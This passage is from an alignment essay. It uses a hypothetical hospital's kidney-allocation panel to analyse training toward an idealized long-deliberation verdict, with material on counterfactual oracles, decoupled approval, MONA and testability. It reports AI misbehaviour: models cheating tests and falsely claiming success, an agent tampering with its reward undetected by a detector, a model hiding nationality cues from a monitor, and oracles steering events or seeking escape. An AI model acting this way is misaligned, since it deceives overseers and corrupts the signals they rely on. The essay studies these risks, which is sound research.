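Equal ratings give a 50% chance of winning, and a 400-point deficit gives 9%. The researchers fitted lines that relate a model's general ability to its skill in each role. They then calculated how often a chain of models would succeed if each one oversaw a slightly stronger one and every step had to succeed. Across a 400-point gap in general ability, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% at finding hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

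Debate did best partly because, on one set of factual questions, judges improved as general ability increased but debaters didn't. On another set, neither improved much. The calculation also assumes that the linear trends fitted to 2025 models continue beyond them.

Sandwiching can't expose mistakes that the experts share. If the administrators matched the 40-hour panel on every pair, the hospital would know that their method works on questions the panel can settle, but the thousand-year panel might still overrule both.

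### Running the deliberation at several lengths

In a depth test, the hospital runs the deliberation at several feasible lengths on a random sample of cases and records how often the verdict changes. If changes become rare as the lengths grow, that is some evidence that a much longer deliberation would change few verdicts.

The numbers in this example are invented. A panel records which draft it prefers in each of 500 pairs after 37.5 minutes, and again after 2.5, 10 and 40 hours, so each period is four times as long as the one before.

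| Increase in time | Verdicts that reverse | Share | 95% sampling range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 minutes to 2.5 hours | 100 | 20% | 16.5–23.5% |
| 2.5 to 10 hours | 60 | 12% | 9.2–14.8% |
| 10 to 40 hours | 36 | 7.2% | 4.9–9.5% |

Each share is 0.6 times the one above it. If this ratio stayed constant, the next three increases would reverse 4.3%, 2.6% and 1.6% of verdicts, and all future reversals would add up to

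7.2 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 10.8 points

At 2,000 working hours a year, a thousand years is about eight more fourfold increases, and by then 10.6 of the 10.8 points would have occurred. The thousand-year panel is therefore predicted to disagree with the 40-hour panel on at most about 11% of pairs, because some verdicts would reverse twice and end where they started.

This is a rough figure. Even if the ratio is constant, sampling error in the three shares gives the total a 95% range of roughly 5 to 22 points. If 43 verdicts had reversed at the last step instead of 36, the ratio of the last two shares would be 0.72, and the same formula would give nearly 22 points. A much larger sample would be hard to collect, since 500 reviews at 40 hours each already take the panel ten working years.

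The hospital also has to decide who deliberates at each length. A panel that continues its own work may defend its earlier verdict. A fresh panel may disagree for reasons unrelated to time, just as people in Keswani and colleagues' study sometimes changed their answers when they saw the same case again. The hospital can measure this kind of disagreement by having separate panels work for the same length of time. If 6% of verdicts differ between them, only about 14, 6 and 1.2 points of the three shares come from the extra time. The ratio is then not constant, so the figure of 10.8 points no longer follows.

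A single late discovery can invalidate the extrapolation. Suppose the transplant records count each patient's wait from the day a doctor put them on the list. It takes 2,000 hours of comparing the records with clinic files to discover that some doctors list their patients a year early. Every panel that learns this decides against giving credit for waiting time, and half of the 500 verdicts reverse.

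No panel can make the discovery in 40 hours, so the table looks the same whether the problem exists or not. The next two increases, to 160 and 640 hours, also go as predicted. The increase to 2,560 hours reverses about 50% of verdicts instead of the predicted 1.6%.

Testing 50,000 pairs instead of 500 wouldn't help, because none of the 40-hour reviews contains the missing information. One much longer review might help. A 2,560-hour review takes as long as 64 ordinary ones, and it would expose this problem because so many pairs depend on the same records. The hospital could reasonably spend part of its budget on such a review, but the next discovery might take 10,000 hours.

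People change their minds because of new considerations as well as by gradual drift. When Keswani and colleagues interviewed people about kidney patients, two people, when asked for their reasons, changed their view of whether a patient's dependents matter. Another began to treat the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant as a sign of quality of life.

Depth tests on models are much cheaper. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested two mid-sized models on 60 competition mathematics problems at 32 lengths of reasoning, from 500 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words). The better model's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 55.8% at 12,000 tokens, then slipped to 54.9%. They also report that after about 7,000 tokens, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This is doubtful, because it conflicts with their finding that accuracy kept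 rising until 12,000 tokens.

Zhou and colleagues read 80 of the changes from right to wrong, and in 67.5% of them the model had openly reconsidered a right answer and rejected it. They could tell good reversals from bad ones because they had the correct answers. The hospital wouldn't have those answers, so it would see only that a verdict had changed.

The measurement also requires the model to deliberate for longer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes an experiment that limited models' reasoning to 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens and recorded how many they used. GPT-5.1 used an average of 116 to 118 tokens under all three limits, so its answers could have looked stable because it never reasoned for longer.

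The models' biases didn't reliably shrink when their reasoning grew longer. A one-line instruction to restate the numbers in the question reduced the influence of an irrelevant number in all five questions that tested for it, though five are too few to be sure. So a verdict can stay the same however long a model reasons and still be wrong for a reason that a small change of procedure would fix.

Extra time may also help with some mistakes more than others. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that a larger reasoning budget raised a model's score for detecting omissions in clinical notes from 0.570 to 0.670. Its detection of added or altered content improved more, though this result comes from only 20 pairs of notes. In the kidney example, the late discovery concerns something missing from the records, the kind of problem these judges were worse at finding.

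### Asking the same thing in different ways

Consistency tests don't require a verdict from anyone, so the hospital can apply them directly to guesses about the thousand-year panel. The simplest test is to swap the order of the drafts. If the estimator gives Draft B 74% when it reads B second, it should also give B 74% when it reads B first. The hospital can also reword the question or add an irrelevant number.

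Good models still fail some of these tests. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested frontier models by having them choose between two designs for a machine-learning experiment, one of which contained a single deliberate flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and the order of the designs affected their answers.

Sensitivity to the order of the drafts isn't always an error in the estimator. If the order would affect the specified panel's judgment, an accurate estimator should predict that effect, unless the specification averages over both orders.

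Logically linked questions allow a stricter test. Suppose the estimator assigns a 60% chance that the thousand-year panel would keep credit for waiting time, a 50% chance that it would prefer Draft B if it kept the credit, and a 45% chance that it would do both. These estimates are inconsistent, because the first two imply a 30% chance of both.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such a conflict by how much a trader could gain from it without risk. The trader looks for three consistent figures that would outscore the estimator's by the same amount whatever the panel decided. Here those figures are about 64%, 58% and 37%, and the guaranteed gain is 0.024 on a logarithmic scoring scale. The gain would be zero if the estimator's figures were consistent.

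A conflict proves that at least one of the figures is wrong, though it doesn't identify which. Passing the test proves much less, because an estimator that always picks the shorter draft also gives the same answer however the drafts are ordered or the question is worded. Training the estimator to pass weakens the test further, because the estimator can learn to make its related answers agree without making them more accurate.

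### More judges with the same mistakes

The hospital could also give the same pair to several panels or models that work separately. If they all agree, the strength of that evidence depends on whether they tend to make the same mistakes. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for ten judges, using five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each. The correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. As n grows, the formula approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand such judges would provide less information than five independent ones.

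More accurate judges shared more of their mistakes. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The correlation between frontier models from different providers was 0.42, compared with 0.40 between models from Google alone. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models share more errors, but it found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers. Using another type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one cheaper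 model built for scoring.

Hossain and colleagues did find less overlap between strong and weak models. Adding five small models to six frontier ones made the group equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But this more independent group was less accurate than the three strongest models alone, whose majority vote on that dataset was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven.

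Surgeons who trained together and read the same journals may share mistakes too, though nobody can infer how many from figures about models. To measure how correlated the surgeons' mistakes are, the hospital would need questions with trusted answers. It couldn't use this method to find a mistake that every available judge makes about the thousand-year verdict.

### Whether models do better after a discussion

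Judges might correct each other's mistakes if they talk. Researchers have tested this with models on forecasting and estimation, where a right answer exists or eventually appears.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave 202 questions from a forecasting tournament to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model made a forecast, read all three models' forecasts and reasons, and then revised its own. When all three had the same background information, their average log loss, a measure of error that penalizes confident mistakes heavily, fell by about 4%, from 0.501 to 0.481. When each had different information, the loss fell by a similar amount, but that result could be due to chance. Three copies of one model showed no improvement.

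This is fairly weak evidence of a benefit. Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without adjusting for their number, and a standard adjustment would raise the p-value of the main result from 0.017 to 0.068.

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* describes a livelier discussion, in which three small models exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds. They first estimated how many plastic disks were in a jar. The average of their separate guesses was typically off by a factor of about 2.8, and the answer they agreed on was typically off by a factor of about 2.5.

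The models also predicted 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup before the matches took place. On 31 of them, the combined forecasts of groups that had talked were more accurate than the combined forecasts made separately. The groups' forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on Polymarket, a betting market, even though the models had no recent news about the teams.

Copies of one model again gained nothing from talking to each other about the jars. Google's model was the best single model on the jars and the football, and it beat the mixed group on both, but a different model was best at judging research papers. The main argument for using a mixed group is that a developer without the answers wouldn't know which model to trust on a new task.

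Agreement among judges is hardly independent evidence once they have discussed a case. When the models rated suspicious behaviour by an AI agent and then discussed it, 417 of 447 later individual ratings repeated the group's answer. If the hospital also wants to count votes, it should therefore record each judge's opinion before they talk.

A group can also persuade a member to give up a right answer. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often.

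All of these discussions were short, with either a single revision or about 200 words of chat. They provide little evidence about whether a deliberation a thousand times longer would keep improving.

### Searching for drafts that the estimator overrates

An estimator can do well on typical cases and still be a bad target for training, because training pushes the drafting system toward whatever the estimator scores highest. The hospital can imitate this pressure by having the system write many drafts and picking the ones with the best scores. It can then give those drafts a longer review than the one the estimator learned to predict.

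Suppose the true quality of drafts has a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimator's errors average zero, have a standard deviation of 5, and are unrelated to quality. If both follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among 1,000 drafts will score about 36 points above average. Roughly 29 of those points reflect true quality and 7 are error. The draft is very good, but the estimator overrates it even though its errors on random drafts average zero.

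Rare, large errors do more damage. Suppose one draft in 500 has a flaw that adds 60 points to its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 drafts would then have the flaw about 86% of the time. A held-out test of 200 random drafts would have a 67% chance of including no draft with the flaw, so it could easily miss the problem.

The hospital can repeat the search with 10, 100 and 1,000 drafts. If the winner's estimated score keeps rising while its rating in the longer review levels off or falls, the search is exploiting the estimator's errors, which researchers call over-optimization. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on mathematics problems without a critic.

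*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that the mistakes optimization produces tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. The clearest current examples are still easy to catch because they come from coding tasks that researchers knew were impossible. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Mistakes in a transplant rule would be harder to catch because nobody knows the right answer to compare it with.

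The hospital could start with known weaknesses. Model judges often overlook omissions, for example, so it could delete an important safeguard from a draft and see whether the score falls. It could also reward a second model for finding drafts that the estimator scores highly but the longer review rejects. If the second model finds none, that is reassuring only if it is good at searching, so the hospital should first plant some flaws and count how many it finds. If the hospital later trains the estimator on the drafts it misjudged, the next test will need new ones.

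This method can detect only the errors that the longer review catches. If it takes 2,000 hours to discover the problem with the waiting lists, a 200-hour review will approve the same drafts that the estimator does.

### What would count as an approximation

All these tests assume that a guess can be close to or far from the thousand-year verdict. In a discussion with Christiano, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy pointed out that closeness is hard to define. There may not be enough computing power to predict a very long deliberation exactly, so a system would have to approximate it. But it is hard to specify what makes an approximation valid without already having another way to specify what the system should aim for.

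Suppose one estimator misses the thousand-year verdict by 5 points on each of 100 pairs. Another is right on 99 pairs but misses by 90 points on the last, where one draft would deny transplants to a whole group of patients. The second has the smaller average error, 0.9 points compared with 5. If the hospital squares the errors before averaging them, the first has the smaller average, 25 compared with 81. Which estimator is better depends on how much each mistake matters, which is one of the things the thousand-year deliberation was supposed to settle.

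The hospital can choose a measure itself, for example by weighting each mistake by the number of patients it affects. This choice becomes part of the specification, so a bad choice is a specification error.

Christiano replied that the system should treat the deliberation's output as unknown and choose the action with the highest expected score, rather than try to predict the output. If the system assigns a 70% chance to the panel ending at 10% and a 30% chance to it ending at 60%, it should use the weighted average, 25%. On this view, an approximation is a reasonable state of uncertainty about the verdict.

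That shows how to act on a set of probabilities, but the hospital still has to decide which probabilities are reasonable. One system might put the chance of a late discovery about waiting lists at 50%, and another at 1%. Each could maximize its own expected score and choose a different draft, and the 40-hour verdicts would fit both equally well.

For short-term forecasts, people can settle such disagreements by waiting to see who was right. Kosoy has also studied optimal predictors, which are mathematical methods for guessing the results of computations too long to run. They are defined by their behavior in the limit, so the definition allows almost any answer about the two drafts the hospital has to choose between.

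## Whether a target that exists nowhere is harder to manipulate

Because the thousand-year verdict doesn't exist anywhere, the hospital can't look it up and an AI system can't tamper with it. If the hospital rewarded its drafting system based on the panel's actual ratings, the system could increase its reward without improving its drafts. It could mislead the people who prepare the panel's files, write drafts that play on the surgeons' prejudices, or change a stored rating from 20% to 80%. A system that really aimed at the thousand-year verdict would have no reason to do any of this.

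The best argument for an unobservable target is that it may be harder to manipulate. Researchers have developed much of this argument for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

An oracle can influence the world through its answers. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a prediction performative when it can change what it predicts, which may make the prediction wrong or make it come true.

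Suppose a company's shares will trade at $60 in three months if nobody sees a forecast. If a trusted oracle publishes one, investors react and the price becomes

0.7 × 60 + 0.6 × forecast

A forecast of $60 pushes the price to $78, so it misses by $18. A forecast of $105 produces a price of $105. An oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts therefore does best by answering $105, although nothing about the company justifies that price. In a real market, a forecast of $0 might also come true if it frightened enough investors and customers to bankrupt the company.

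Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that the danger comes from how the oracle chooses between such answers. People who consult an oracle want its answer to influence them, but when several answers would each come true if given, its rule for picking one gives it some control over events. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, warn that this could end badly, since life is fairly chaotic and the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead or under an AI's control.

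### An answer that counts only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks a question whose answer an automatic system can check later, such as the share price in three months.
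2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw determines whether anyone will see it.
3. Usually the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and then read the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw produces an "erasure", and nobody reads the answer. The automatic system waits for the real price and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the real price, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true expectation. One example is −(F − o)². Since only unread answers can earn anything, the best answer is the expected price given that nobody reads the forecast, which is $60. A message that talks people into releasing the oracle earns nothing. If people read it, the reward is already fixed at zero,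 and if they don't, it can't persuade them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies, using the same formula as in the share example. Its error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones, because publication changed the profits.

Heitzig objects that the answer describes the wrong world once somebody has read it. The investor who reads "$60" will see a price of $78. But sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true.

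Investors react to a forecast, but the imagined panel behind the hospital's thousand-year verdict never sees the estimator's output unless the specification includes it. The verdict is therefore the same whether or not anyone reads the prediction. However, step 4 is impossible for a verdict that never arrives, so the hospital can run the procedure only with its 40-hour panel, which amounts to counterfactual oversight. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains this equivalence and adds that the oracle's output must stay hidden until the label exists. The panel may study the two drafts, but it mustn't see the estimator's 74% before it reaches its own figure.

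Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose limiting the oracle to a short list of safe answers. The estimator already comes close to this, since a whole percentage can take only 101 values and leaves no room for a persuasive message. The drafting system writes up to eleven pages, which is ample room for one. Even with short answers, two oracles that each send five harmless bits could together send a dangerous ten-bit message.

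### Taking one action and asking about another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to systems that act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system takes an action and receives a score for it. If the action interferes with the scoring, the system learns from the corrupted score. Under decoupled approval, the system picks two actions independently by the same method. It carries out one, the supervisor gives an opinion of the other, and the system learns only from that opinion.

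Suppose the system can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the computer records next. Ordinary training records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so the system learns to tamper. The decoupled version records these scores:

| Action carried out | Score if the question is about working | Score if the question is about tampering |
|---|---|---|
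| Working | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average, if each is equally likely | 6 | 5 |

Tampering inflates both averages by the same amount. Working keeps its lead of one point, so training favours it.

The researchers tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The computer stored each score as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. They trained the agent with two standard algorithms, policy gradients and Q-learning.

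| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary rewards, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
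| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so 6% is a reasonable baseline for accidental disturbance. The detector had flagged 98% of an earlier agent's episodes, but the agent trained against it learned to shift each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Much of the improvement came from approval itself, which covers an action's long-term effects and lets the agent learn from one step at a time. The approval in the experiment came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more reliable than a person's would be. The theory also assumes that tampering shifts every score equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions raise only their own scores. If adopting a short rule led the hospital's surgeons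 to like short rules, later questions about short rules would get inflated scores, and decoupling wouldn't correct for that.

### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system to maximize only the reward for its current step. An overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful the step looks for the future, without seeing its results. The system can still learn long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer at the time.

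In one test, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of a Welsh applicant with identical figures, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't catch this. With MONA, the model's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

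The hidden hints returned when the researchers based approval of the rewritten text on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. Approval has to come from someone's judgment of the plan made without seeing the results. An estimator's prediction of a deliberation can meet this condition. But a system trained with MONA can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step, a problem that Farquhar and colleagues say other methods have to address. MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that overseers don't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder. One attraction of an idealized judgment is that a prediction of much longer deliberation might identify such a move as good.

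In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) go further and use no feedback from deployment. Their predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and nothing that happens after it answers may affect its training or the choice between versions of it. The dataset separates facts from reports that somebody said something, so a sentence that expresses a goal counts as evidence about its author. The predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but it is not rewarded for causing them.

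They prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

Before training, some share of the possible predictors at each level of training error is dangerous, and R is the largest such share. C is the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The theorem doesn't give values for R or C. R is arguably small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C is arguably small because no training signal rewards such errors. The guarantee covers a single predictor and excludes data that someone has engineered to steer the predictions.

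When several published answers would each come true, Bengio and colleagues leave the choice among them to a separate program with explicit rules that people can audit. Heitzig would remove the choice by having the oracle report a range that a fixed mathematical rule determines. Under a mild condition, the range runs from the outcome if no answer were published to the outcome reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast. In the share example, the corrected forecasts are $60, $78, $88.80 and so on toward $105, so the oracle would report $60 to $105. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) instead has predictors compete in a zero-sum game, which removes their incentive to influence the outcome.

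### The number in the computer

All these designs, like the hospital, have to train a physical system with physical signals. The drafting system's reward is a number, such as 74, stored in a computer's memory. An estimator calculates it using parameters stored in a file, which were learned from labels that surgeons typed in. Anyone who can change the labels, the parameters or the stored number can change the reward without affecting the thousand-year verdict.

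The estimator can also reward deception without any tampering. If a draft would mislead a panel into rating it highly after 40 hours of review, an accurate estimator of the panel's verdict will also score it highly, even if no panel ever reads it.

An oracle asked about an imaginary world could still pick its answer for the effect it will have on the real one. Rubi and Johannes compare this to asking someone whether Harry Potter could beat Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still choose an answer that will impress their friends. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every effect its answer might have, and they argue that predicting a counterfactual makes an oracle safer only insofar as it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

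In the discussion below Dai's post, alignment researcher Alex Turner made the related objection that the oracle's output could affect the physical system that calculates its error. He argued that making the grading hard to hack has the same problem as locking a dangerous AI in a box, because the developer is still running something that is "looking for ways to hurt you". Dai asked whether the risk would at least be much smaller if the computer simply stored the answer and measured its distance from an independent label. Another participant replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't optimize for hacking the grader. On this view, researchers should study what goal the trained model ends up with.

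Dai then compared three goals a model could have, only one of which is safe. A model whose goal is a low recorded error would change the record if it could. A model whose goal is to match the label has no reason to change the record, but it might break out of its container and change the label. The safe model tries to match the label while acting as if it couldn't influence the label. As long as none of them gets a chance to cheat, all three give the same answers and get the same training scores. Dai thought the safe model was a rather unnatural kind of agent and wondered whether training could reliably produce it.

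A model that aimed at the thousand-year verdict would have the right motive without any pretence, because it can't influence that verdict. But the hospital trains its estimator on 40-hour labels, and a model that aims at those labels fits them at least as well as one that aims at the verdict. The protection depends on the model having learned the intended target, for which the hospital has no labels.

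### Problems that random erasure leaves open

Dai lists four further problems, none of them specific to counterfactual oracles, and objects to calling the design safe while they remain.

The first concerns interference from outside. An oracle might conclude that it is probably inside a simulation whose operators will change the labels at a particular moment. If it then predicts the changed labels, its answer could serve those operators even if it is really on Earth.

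A hostile AI or government on Earth could have the same effect. The estimator predicts the figure that the database will contain after the panel reports, perhaps weeks later. Suppose the panel would say 30%, and the estimator sees a 10% chance that someone will take over the database and enter 100%. Its best prediction under a squared-error score is

0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 100 = 37

The expected tampering has moved today's answer by seven points, even though nobody has changed a label. If takeover were nearly certain, the estimator would output almost exactly what the attacker wanted. Defining the target as the thousand-year verdict excludes the attacker's influence from the target, but only an estimator that had learned this definition would be unaffected by the attack.

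Approximation can also be unsafe. A model that can't predict a person exactly might rely on something that reasons like a person but has different values. A thousand-year deliberation could only be approximated very roughly, and the model might in effect consult an imaginary committee that argues well but cares little about patients. Rubi and Johannes add that when nobody can check predictions about a counterfactual world, training may favour a version of that world that is easier to predict but less accurate.

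Finally, training may produce a model with a goal other than accuracy on the current case. Participants in the discussion were most concerned about models that also try to do well on future cases. One of them imagined an algorithm that completely scrambles the model after every failure and leaves it unchanged after every success. Eventually, only a model that keeps succeeding survives, and it may keep succeeding by influencing which questions come next. Gradient descent adjusts a model using only its error on the current case, so it has no obvious mechanism for favoring such models. Hubinger still found it plausible that a model with longer-term goals could be simpler and therefore easier for training to find.

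The hospital could create this pressure by accident. If it ran ten estimators for a year and kept the one with the best record, it would favour any estimator whose answers had made the panel's later verdicts easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection.

### When another oracle's answer gets out

An erasure hides one oracle's answer, but other oracles may be answering the same question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what will happen if nobody sees its own answer, on the assumption that people will see the other's.

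In the share example, suppose each of two oracles has a separate 1% chance of erasure. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, the second one's is public 99% of the time, and investors react to it. If both oracles settle on the same forecast p, then

p = 0.99 × (42 + 0.6p) + 0.01 × 60

The solution is about $104, so together the oracles almost reach the self-fulfilling forecast of $105, although neither learned from an occasion when people saw its own answer. If a single random draw hid both forecasts at once, each oracle would learn to answer $60. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that separate developers would have to coordinate to share a draw.

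The same problem can arise with one developer. If people ask a second oracle after an erasure, the first can anticipate this, so Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking again. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would comply, because operators want all their questions answered and may ask the same thing in other words. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) also argues that an oracle is unlikely to remain the only one, because building it would be evidence that others could exist.

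Transplant panels could be vulnerable to this too. If surgeons read the published predictions of other hospitals' estimators, their 40-hour verdicts will partly reflect those predictions, and training on those verdicts will push their own hospital's estimator to agree with the others. The thousand-year verdict stays independent if the specification gives the imagined panel no access to any estimator's output.

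### Steering someone who exists only in a definition

Dai raised a separate objection to Christiano's 2012 formalization, in which an emulated person outputs a number that the AI tries to raise. The AI can't send this person a message, but the person may reason about the AI, and what they infer depends on what the AI is like.

Suppose the person is choosing between a demanding scoring rule and an easy one. They work out that the AI would behave harmlessly under the easy rule and cause a disaster under the demanding one, so they choose the easy rule. The AI gets an easier goal because of how it would have behaved, without any physical contact with the person. Decision theorists call this acausal influence. On further thought, Dai considered it a pretty strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the hypothetical person is supposed to output.

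One participant replied that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. The emulated person should therefore accept none, avoid simulating the AI, and output a result blindly. They would have to take the same care with any other dangerous AI they might run on their powerful computer.

Christiano answered that the person would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they control it. A score that doesn't depend on the AI's behaviour can't guide that behaviour. The other participant then said that the AI should be able to affect its score but not the people who write the scoring rule. On one reading of Christiano's view, even this separation is a precaution that the emulated people could relax once they understood enough theory to do so safely.

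This reply relies on the deliberator's competence. If the emulated person gives in to the AI's implied threat, the idealized judgment includes that surrender, and a perfect estimator will reproduce it. The hospital would then have made a specification error that no test of the estimator could detect.

The kidney panel is less exposed, because it can compare two allocation rules without predicting the system that wrote them. But it has to read the drafts, and an argument the system includes in Draft B might mislead the panel for all thousand years. The hospital could reduce this risk by specifying that the panel sees only the rules, in a standard format. It could also forbid the panel to study the drafting system, but the panel might then miss hidden flaws in the drafts.

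### What the design removes and what it moves

| Way to gain | If the reward is a real rating | If the target is the thousand-year verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a prediction that makes itself true | Possible if the raters see it | Removed, if the specification keeps predictions from the panel |
| Alter the record | Change the stored rating | Change the labels, the estimator or its output |
| Write a misleading draft | It has to mislead the people who rate it | It has to get a high score from the estimator, which learned from a 40-hour panel |
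| Be an AI whose predicted behaviour sways the judge | Possible, and people can question the judge | Possible if the judge reasons about the AI, and nobody can question the judge |

The hypothetical target still has some advantage in the second row. If the hospital reviews one draft in 100, it has far fewer human verdicts to protect than if a panel rated every draft. But each of those verdicts stands for about 100 drafts, so falsifying one does more damage than falsifying one of the panel's ratings.

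## Deciding what may be certified

Suppose an outside reviewer must accept or reject the hospital's claim that it trained its drafting system toward the thousand-year verdict. The hospital may mean only that it wrote a specification, chose pairs of drafts at random for panel review, and trained the estimator on the panel's verdicts. The reviewer can confirm this from the records. But the hospital may also mean that the estimator's scores are close to what the thousand-year panel would say. Patients have more reason to care about this second claim, and no test results can establish it without further assumptions.

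### Two estimators that pass the same tests

Suppose two estimators, F and G, can each predict the verdict that would be reached on any pair of drafts after any length of deliberation. The longest review that anyone will ever pay for is 2,560 hours.

| Length of deliberation | Human verdict | F's prediction | G's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 hours | 75% | 75% | 75% |
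| 2,560 hours | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 1,000 years | Nobody runs it | 70% | 35% |

F and G also match the human verdict on every other pair of drafts, at every length up to 2,560 hours. The reviewer can see that they disagree about the thousand-year verdict but can't tell which is right.

Let D be everything the reviewer could record, including both estimators' predictions and every human verdict. D contains no thousand-year verdict. Unless something connects the shorter verdicts to that one, D is equally likely whether the panel would end at 70% or at 35%:

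P(D | 70%) = P(D | 35%)

A test is a rule for accepting or rejecting an estimator based on D. Since D is equally likely whether F is right or wrong, any such rule accepts F equally often either way. A rule that accepts F 95% of the time when F is right also accepts it 95% of the time when F is wrong. A reviewer who gave F a 60% chance of being right before the tests should still give it 60% after ten thousand of them.

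An estimator that outputs only one figure for each pair would fail the usual test if it correctly answered 35%, because it would miss the 40-hour verdict by 40 points. The hospital's estimator would pass with 74%.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a similar result about testing whether a model is aligned. Two hypotheses about a model are equivalent under a test if they give every possible set of results the same probability, and a hypothesis is verifiable only if no other is equivalent to it. When a model can pick up signs that someone is testing it, good behaviour in a finite test shows only that it is one of the many possible models that behave well in that test. Such tests can still reveal failures. A model that misbehaves only outside tests may also eventually do so where people can see it, whereas no one will ever see the thousand-year verdict.

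Santos-Grueiro suggests adding evidence from inside the model. A researcher at ARC, speaking personally, describes a plan to track the structure that forms in a model during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail. The method must work without assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. It might show that F reached 70% by counting pages, which would be a good reason to reject F. But if both estimators reason sensibly from the records, a full account of how they work still wouldn't show what the panel would conclude.

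### Assumptions that could separate them

The proof fails if something connects the verdicts people can observe to the one they can't. One candidate is smooth convergence, the assumption that each increase in time changes the verdict by less than the one before. Suppose the increase from 640 to 2,560 hours moved the verdict by 2 points, and each further fourfold increase moves it by at most 0.6 times as much as the last. All the later changes then add up to at most

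2 × 0.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 3 points

The thousand-year verdict must be between 67% and 73%, so the reviewer can reject G.

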